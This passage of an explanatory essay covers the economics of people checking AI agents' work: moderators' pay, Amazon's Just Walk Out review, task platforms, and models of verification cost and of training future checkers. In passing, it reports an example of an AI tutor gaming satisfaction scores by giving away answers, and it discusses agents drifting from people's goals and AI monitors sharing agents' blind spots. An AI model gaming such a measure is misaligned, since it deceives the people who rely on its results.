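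Beginners face a different difficulty, because agents now do the simple tasks they used to learn from. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. One law firm in the interviews has its junior lawyers go through AI drafts with senior colleagues. This gives the juniors practice in judging drafts, but it takes up senior lawyers' time, which the firm was probably hoping to save.

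### Review centres

Companies with many similar cases often pay a contractor to run an office where people review them all day. About half of Waymo's remote workers are in the Philippines, for example. Social media companies have used such offices for years to decide on posts that their software can't classify with confidence. Moderators also handle user complaints, which would exist without AI, so not all their work is human-in-the-loop.

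Content moderation is easier to measure because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many people moderate content in EU languages. TikTok's first report, in autumn 2023, listed 6,125 moderators. No comparable law requires banks to report how many people check their AI's decisions.

Pay depends heavily on location. In 2019 *The Verge* reported that the contractor Cognizant paid its Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona, $28,800 a year. In 2022 *Time* reported that some Facebook moderators employed by the contractor Sama in Nairobi took home as little as $1.50 an hour, or about $3,100 for a year of full-time work.

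The Phoenix moderators had two 15-minute breaks, half an hour for lunch and nine minutes a day of "wellness time" to recover from what they had seen. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former US moderators, many of whom had developed post-traumatic stress or other mental health problems. Reviewing invoices is far less distressing, but an invoice reviewer may also have a quota and no say in how the software works.

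Sama's staff in Nairobi also labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, which used the labels to train a filter. Although some of the same problems with pay and distress arose, this was training-data work, so counting everyone at Sama would overstate how many people help AI systems already in use.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

Customers may not know that a review centre exists. Shops with Amazon's Just Walk Out system have no till. Cameras and shelf sensors record what people take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In April 2024 the news site *The Information* reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India who watched and labelled videos. It also reported that people had needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50.

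If these figures are right, the exception rate was 70%, but Amazon wanted 5%. Receipts sometimes arrived hours after shoppers had left the shop, which could have given them a clue.

Amazon called the account inaccurate. It said nobody in India watched shoppers live, and that the workers' main job was to annotate shopping videos to improve the system. It said the workers also confirmed a "small minority" of purchases when the software couldn't tell with confidence what someone had taken. Amazon did not give a percentage.

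The dispute is partly about what counts as review. The 1,000 workers both checked purchases and labelled videos for future models, so we can't tell from their number how many people the shops needed day to day. The figure of 700 in 1,000 would be a better measure of this, but it comes from a press report that Amazon disputes.

At the time, Amazon was replacing Just Walk Out in its larger US grocery shops with trolleys that add up the bill as customers shop. It kept the system in smaller shops and continued to sell it to other businesses. It would be wrong to conclude that people had secretly run the shops and that Amazon gave up on the system when this came out.

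### Work bought by the task

Companies can also pay people for tasks that take only a few seconds. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a website for such tasks, after using a similar arrangement to find duplicate pages in its own shop. It advertised the service as "artificial artificial intelligence" because a program could request an answer from a person just as it would from another program.

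The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri studied people in the United States and India who did such tasks, and described their lives in *Ghost Work* (2019). In one example, which closely resembles an AI agent passing an exception to a person, an Uber driver shaves off his beard and the software can't match his selfie to his stored photo. Without the driver's knowledge, the pictures go to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether to let him start driving.

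Gray and Suri call this the paradox of automation's last mile. When software takes over a task, it leaves some cases that only people can settle, and when engineers automate those, new ones appear elsewhere. The beard case is a good example because the task didn't exist before the software began checking faces. The theory doesn't predict whether there will be as many new tasks as those that disappear.

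These workers can live anywhere the platform operates and pays. Hara and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers in 2018 and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The calculation included unpaid time, such as time spent searching for tasks or doing work that customers rejected. Customers could keep the work they rejected, even if they gave no convincing reason for rejecting it. The tasks ranged from academic surveys to image labelling, so these figures don't measure what people checking live AI systems earned.

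Counts of registered profiles can also overstate how many people find work on these platforms. The economists Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany estimated in 2021 that online labour platforms had 163 million registered profiles worldwide. About 14 million of those people had ever found work there, and only 3.3 million had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. RentAHuman has 787,000 profiles and a similar gap between the number of people who sign up and the number who get paid.

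Most of the well-paid task work today is for training models. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying over $1.5 million a day to some 30,000 contractors, many of them doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Their hourly rates are often above $80, but the total averages about $50 per contractor per day, so most must have worked few hours or not at all on a typical day. Because they mainly produce examples and grade answers for future models, their rates could easily mislead someone about what a company pays to have an agent's work checked.

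### The best available figures

The figures can't be added up to give a total, because some overlap and several count something close to human-in-the-loop work instead of the work itself.

| Figure | What it counts | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% of US working hours | Time in which workers used generative AI | August 2025 | Covers all use and predates most current agents |
| 2.8% of US job advertisements | Advertisements asking for AI skills | 2025 | Few are for checking AI work |
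| 22% of Claude sessions | Meta-work by Anthropic's staff | Spring 2026 | Counts sessions instead of hours, at one unusual firm |
| 6 agent hours per employee hour | Work by agents that Anthropic's staff started | August 2026 | Doesn't measure people's time |
| Two-thirds of 58 companies | Claude customers hiring less because of AI | November 2026 | Not a representative sample, and gives no review hours |
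| About a third of chats | Klarna's customer service chats that people handled | Early 2024 | Old, from the company itself, and ignores how long chats took |
| About 70 people on duty | Waymo's remote workers worldwide | February 2026 | One company, with no figure for time spent helping cars |
| 6,125 people | TikTok's moderators for the EU | Autumn 2023 | Includes work on users' complaints |
| 700 of every 1,000 sales | Just Walk Out purchases that people reviewed | 2022 | A press report that Amazon disputes |
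| 3.3 million people | Online freelancers with a record of paid work | 2021 | Covers every kind of online work, including training data |

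## What happens to this work as AI improves

A better agent needs less help with each case, but people may also give it many more cases. The time they spend on exceptions is

hours = number of cases × exception rate × time per exception.

The wholesaler processes 10,000 invoices a month. With an exception rate of 5% and 12 minutes per exception, its staff spend 100 hours a month on exceptions. Suppose a better agent halves the exception rate. It will probably settle the easy exceptions first. If half of the old exceptions took 6 minutes and half took 18, only the 18-minute ones remain. The average time per exception rises by half, so the monthly hours fall by only a quarter, to 75. If the wholesaler then grows to 60,000 invoices a month, exceptions take 450 hours a month, 4.5 times as long as at the start.

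| Number of cases | Exception rate | Time per exception | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Halved | 1.5× | 0.75× |
| 6× | Halved | 1.5× | 4.5× |
| 6× | Cut to a tenth | 1.5× | 0.9× |
| 6× | Cut to a tenth | 3× | 1.8× |

Total human time falls only if the time saved per case outweighs the growth in cases. If human time per case falls by a quarter, for example, the total falls as long as the number of cases grows by less than a third.

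These hours exclude checking the payments that went through without an exception. At six minutes each, checking all of them takes 950 hours a month before the wholesaler grows and 5,850 hours afterwards. Checking a random 299, enough to show that the error rate is below 1%, takes about 30 hours in both cases. The choice of method affects the total far more than the better agent does.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in late 2025. Total interventions would still have risen if the number of sessions grew by more than 64%.

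### Whether demand grows enough

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten, the firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but twenty if the lower price leads them to want 200. The effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In this example, where labour is the only cost, employment grows if the elasticity is above 1.

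In human-in-the-loop work, demand has to respond more strongly to a lower price, because people account for only part of the cost of a case. If they account for half, a 1% cut in human time per case lowers the price by 0.5%. Sales then have to rise by more than 1% to keep total human hours from falling, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 2.

Cheaper computing, by contrast, lowers the price of using AI without reducing the human help each case needs, so any extra demand adds to the human hours. A price cut by an AI company can therefore create work for reviewers at the same time as a more reliable model reduces it.

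Easier invoice processing will hardly change the number of invoices the wholesaler receives, since it won't lead the wholesaler to buy more tiles. The hours its staff spend on invoices will probably fall unless the business grows for other reasons. The amount of software work is more likely to grow. Anthropic's staff said 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done, which implies about 37% more work than without it. Even with that increase, human hours would fall if each task took less than 73% of the time it used to.

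Over the long run, the number of cases may also grow faster than the share needing human help shrinks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that people's share of tasks falls slowly even in an economy that eventually automates everything. In their model, this share follows a power law, so each halving takes longer than the last. If exception rates fell in the same way while the number of cases grew by a fixed percentage a year, total hours of human work would eventually rise. But the model describes whole tasks, and exception rates may fall faster.

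### When checking limits what AI can do

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is reducing the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.) If this is right, the supply of people who can check the work will limit how much the economy gains from AI.

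Their theory starts with two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × delay before the truth comes out ÷ experience of the checker.

Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate, but the cost to verify depends on how soon a mistake shows. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay in the cost because someone is responsible for the result until then. Other things being equal, verification costs less with an experienced checker because she can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

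A firm uses an agent if automating a task costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result if doing so costs less than the budget for checking that task. These two tests divide work into four zones, shown here with an invented economy of 100 tasks.

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper? | Can people afford to check? | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with thorough tests | 40 |
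| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A ten-year business strategy | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Counting pallets | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a future chief executive | 20 |

Of 100 tasks, agents can do 70 cheaply and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference of 20 percentage points the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks that fall in both groups. The other 30 tasks that agents can do make up the runaway risk zone, and the other 10 that people can afford to check are artisan tasks. The gap is smaller than the runaway risk zone because the artisan tasks are subtracted from it. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap only as a rough gauge of danger.

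If agents became cheap enough to do all 100 tasks and checking didn't change, the safe zone would grow from 40 tasks to 50 and the runaway risk zone from 30 to 50. Better AI would therefore add more work that people can't trust than work that they can.

The researchers call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning that it falls partly on others and stays hidden at first. Its size depends on how much work agents do, what share of it is impractical to check, and how far the agents' goals differ from what people want. One of their examples is an AI tutor that scores well on student satisfaction by giving away the answers. The school sees good ratings for years before it finds out how little the students learned.

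### The future supply of checkers

Catalini and colleagues also expect the number of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and agents are taking over the routine tasks that beginners used to practise on. The researchers call this the "missing junior loop". In its simplest form,

yearly change in experience = routine work + deliberate practice − *d* × existing experience,

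where *d* is the share of experience that fades each year. Experience settles where the gains equal the losses, at (routine work + practice) ÷ *d*.

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on practice, and experience fades by 10% a year. Their stock of experience settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4 units. If agents then take over half of the routine work, the stock slowly falls towards 2, which would eventually double the cost of verification if wages stay the same. After five years, the stock is still 3.2 units and verification costs about 25% more. A company that lost this source of experience in 2026 could therefore not notice a shortage of expertise until the 2030s.

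Their equation leaves out what people learn while checking. A junior lawyer who reviews an AI's drafts with a senior colleague surely learns something, but the equation includes that learning only if the firm treats the session as practice. The argument also depends on wages. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suppose that pay rises faster than experience, so a more experienced checker costs more per check. A less experienced workforce would then make checking cheaper, unless the shortage itself pushed up wages.

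Experts also help to automate their own work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". When an accountant corrects a supplier code, her correction may train the next model. This weakens her bargaining position, but it also reduces future exceptions. There will be a shortage of checkers only if their number falls faster than the need for them.

Automation may reduce the expertise passed on to beginners even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which beginners acquire the skill of whichever expert they work for. Suppose the best architect in a city automates routine drawings and needs three assistants instead of six, and a mediocre architect hires the other three. Junior employment stays the same and output rises at first, but fewer people learn from the best architect.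 Those who learned from the mediocre one later pass on their weaker skills to their own assistants.

In principle, the three displaced assistants could pay the best architect to keep them, since the training would raise their later earnings. But beginners have little money, and banks won't lend against skills that they can't verify or repossess. Beginners mainly get training in exchange for their work, and automation has made that work less valuable.

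Ide also describes the opposite effect. If automation lets the best architect take on three times as many projects, she may need nine assistants in total, and good methods spread faster. He thinks the early evidence on AI fits the loss of training places better than this expansion, possibly because experts can supervise only a limited number of projects at once.

### Why firms may skip a check

A check can be worthwhile for society and still lose money for the firm that pays for it. If an invoice has a 5% chance of being wrong, the wholesaler's $4 review prevents an average loss of $8. But if other people bear three-quarters of that loss, the review saves the wholesaler only $2, so the wholesaler has no financial reason to do it. The review would then save the wholesaler money only if the chance of error were above 10%, compared with 2.5% if the wholesaler bore the whole loss.

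Catalini and colleagues add that a firm's checking benefits its competitors, because it produces tools and knowledge about failures that others can use. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm. They also expect AI companies to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when an agent gets something wrong.

The argument is weak for the wholesaler's payments, because the wholesaler itself loses the money. It is strong for an agency like Michigan's, whose false fraud accusations hurt the claimants. It may also help explain why so few New York City employers published audits of their hiring software.

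Liability doesn't always make people check, however. Some lawyers still don't look up the cases they cite, despite the risk of fines and suspension. A penalty affects behaviour only if people expect to make the mistake and to get caught.

### How scarce checking really is

Catalini and colleagues' equation for output counts agents' work only if it falls within the verifiable share, even if the agents' goals match people's perfectly. This is too strict for many ordinary tasks. Suppose each invoice the agent pays saves the wholesaler $8 of a clerk's time, and 1% of payments are wrong at a cost of $200 each. The 9,500 unchecked payments save $76,000 and cause $19,000 of losses, a net gain of $57,000. That gain would fall to zero only if the error rate reached 4%.

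The assumption is more reasonable for rare disasters. If one unchecked change in a million could shut down a power grid, a company might run the agent for years, see only savings, and have no way to estimate the loss it was risking.

Catalini and colleagues also assume that AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check. They represent this with a large multiplier on the rate at which agents drift from what people want, but don't estimate its size. The Remote Labor Index provides some support for the assumption, since its automated judge accepted many projects that human judges had rejected. But Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

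An AI checker can be useful even if its errors overlap with the agent's. Suppose it would miss 10% of the agent's mistakes if the two systems' errors were unrelated, but misses 40% because they share blind spots. It still catches more than a clerk who misses half. People can also adopt an agent's errors, as physicians do when they follow a flawed AI recommendation. Catalini and colleagues apply their penalty for shared errors only to AI checkers, which makes human checking look better than the experiments suggest.

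Another premise is that human biology keeps the cost of verification high, but the paper's own formula allows for several ways to lower it, including tools that reveal mistakes sooner and simulations that build experience faster. Formal proof can lower it further for the few tasks it suits, such as checking a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Some delays have nothing to do with human biology, and AI can't easily remove them. A builder who wants to know whether a new tile adhesive will survive ten winters may have to wait ten winters or rely on an imperfect laboratory test.

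The formula probably overstates the cost of such delays. It makes a mistake found after a year 52 times as expensive to verify as one found after a week. For a $200 overpayment, a year's delay costs about $10 in interest at 5%, as long as the supplier is still in business to repay it. Delay costs much more when the damage grows in the meantime, as when other programs come to depend on faulty code.

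### Experts who handle the exceptions

Companies organised work around exceptions long before AI. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why. Finding the right person for each problem takes effort, and so does teaching everyone the answers to rare problems. It is more efficient for most workers to learn the common answers and pass the hard problems up to specialists. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that early empirical research supported many of the theory's implications for human organisations.

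Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI agents to this theory. A worker can solve a share *z* of the problems she meets and asks an expert about the rest. Each request takes the expert *h* units of time, where one unit is the time a worker spends on a problem. The expert is fully busy with *n* workers when

*h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

This is the hours identity applied to one expert, with *n* cases, an exception rate of 1 − *z* and a time of *h* per exception. If workers solve 90% of problems and each exception takes a tenth of a unit of time, one expert can support 100 workers. If they solve 95%, she can support 200.

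Who gains from AI depends on what it knows and whether it can work alone.

| Kind of AI | What changes | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Does routine work as well as the former workers | The best experts supervise agents, and some workers move up to solving exceptions | The most knowledgeable people |
| Also solves exceptions as well as some experts | Agents help the least knowledgeable workers, and some experts move down to routine work | The least and the most knowledgeable |
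| Only gives advice | Workers keep the routine work and get help with hard problems | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

In the first case, the least knowledgeable people are worse off because they compete with agents for routine work and because the best experts, busy with the agents, no longer have time to help them. Restricting AI to giving advice would protect these workers, but Ide and Talamàs find that the economy would produce less.

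Their formulas also imply that better agents can reduce the pay of the experts who supervise them. Computing is plentiful in the model, so renting an agent costs what it could earn by working alone, *z*. An expert who can solve a share *s* of problems and supports *n* agents then earns *n* × (*s* − *z*). If she can solve 98% and the agents 90%, she supports 100 agents and earns 8 units. When the agents improve to 95%, she supports 200 but earns only 6, because she adds less to the work of each one. Only an expert who can solve every problem earns the same in both cases, 10 units.

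Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and agents can do, so nobody is unemployed and experts are always fully busy. In the hours identity, this means that the number of cases always grows enough to offset a lower exception rate. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether the wholesaler's clerk will keep her job, only how people's roles and pay change if there is work for everyone.

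It also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve every problem the other can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that people and AI can then solve problems together that neither could solve alone. Suppose an agent can solve 80% of problems and a clerk 60%. On a single scale, the clerk adds nothing. If their knowledge is unrelated, they can solve 92% of problems between them, even without combining what they know (1 − 0.2 × 0.4). The wholesaler's clerk is closer to this second case, because the dispatcher tells her things the agent could not work out by reasoning.

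### When the last human task becomes more valuable

In some jobs one bad step ruins the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of such work after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to jobs that AI automates one task at a time.

The value of a worker's output is the quality of all her tasks multiplied together. She has a fixed amount of time, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it. If a machine takes over one of four tasks, she has a third more time for each of the other three. If the machine does its task as well as she did, the value of the output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. If the machine is only 42% as good as she was, the value stays the same.

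With two or three of the four tasks automated at the worker's old quality, output is four times its original level. If the machine takes over the fourth task at that quality too, output returns to its original level, because that task no longer gets her full attention. To replace her on it without losing output, the machine would have to match the quality she achieves when she spends the whole day on it.

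Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, and that measures of how many tasks AI could do overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. But a firm that automates the last task saves a whole salary, so Imas expects firms to try hardest to automate jobs with only a few tasks, such as long-haul truck driving. A management consultant has more tasks that AI can help with, but also more left for a person to do. A commenter on Imas's article pointed out that such a worker could grow steadily more valuable until the last task is automated, and then suddenly lose the job.

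This theory fits some kinds of human-in-the-loop work better than others. An accounts clerk with more time for phone calls may settle disputes better and learn more about her suppliers. But a person who spends all day approving an agent's actions may get worse at it, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. The theory relies on people doing a task better when they concentrate on it, and they often don't when the task is watching for rare mistakes.

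Tasks also depend on one another because of their order. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the steps AI carries out tend to come one after another, and that jobs use less AI when the steps it could do are scattered. Hand-overs may be part of the reason. If an agent does steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 and a person does step 3, she has to understand the agent's work before she starts and explain her own when she finishes. A firm may therefore give step 3 to the agent even if it does the step slightly worse than she would, because automating it also removes the hand-overs and can save much more human work than the step itself took.

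### What payroll records can test

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether firms are hiring fewer beginners. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in less exposed ones, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

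The shortfall comes mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment is steady or growing, especially among experienced workers. This fits the first half of the argument about future checkers and Ide and Talamàs's case in which agents do routine work.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. The shortfall remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Some of the occupations had also already diverged before ChatGPT. Responding to an earlier version that reported a 16% decline, Iscenko and Millet (2026) call blaming AI a flawed diagnosis. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which published the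 new figures, says it can't yet determine definitively whether AI is the cause.

Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and they consider the effect on overall unemployment slight. In the ADP records, total employment grew by about 6% and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations by about 4%. These records show no general loss of jobs so far, but they don't show how many hours an accountant spends checking.

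The theories also predict effects on pay. Ide and Talamàs expect the most knowledgeable people to earn more when agents do routine work, and Gans and Goldfarb show that pay can rise when AI takes over part of a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment has so far been in employment rather than base pay. Their finding gives the pay predictions little support, but base pay excludes bonuses and share options, and the best experts may gain most from those.

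The second half of the argument about future checkers remains untested, because people who missed out on a first job in 2024 wouldn't be senior experts yet anyway. The payroll studies also don't link beginners to the experts who train them, so they can't be used to test Ide's theory. He cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. To find out whether this matters, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, record whom they worked under, and then test how many of an agent's mistakes they catch.
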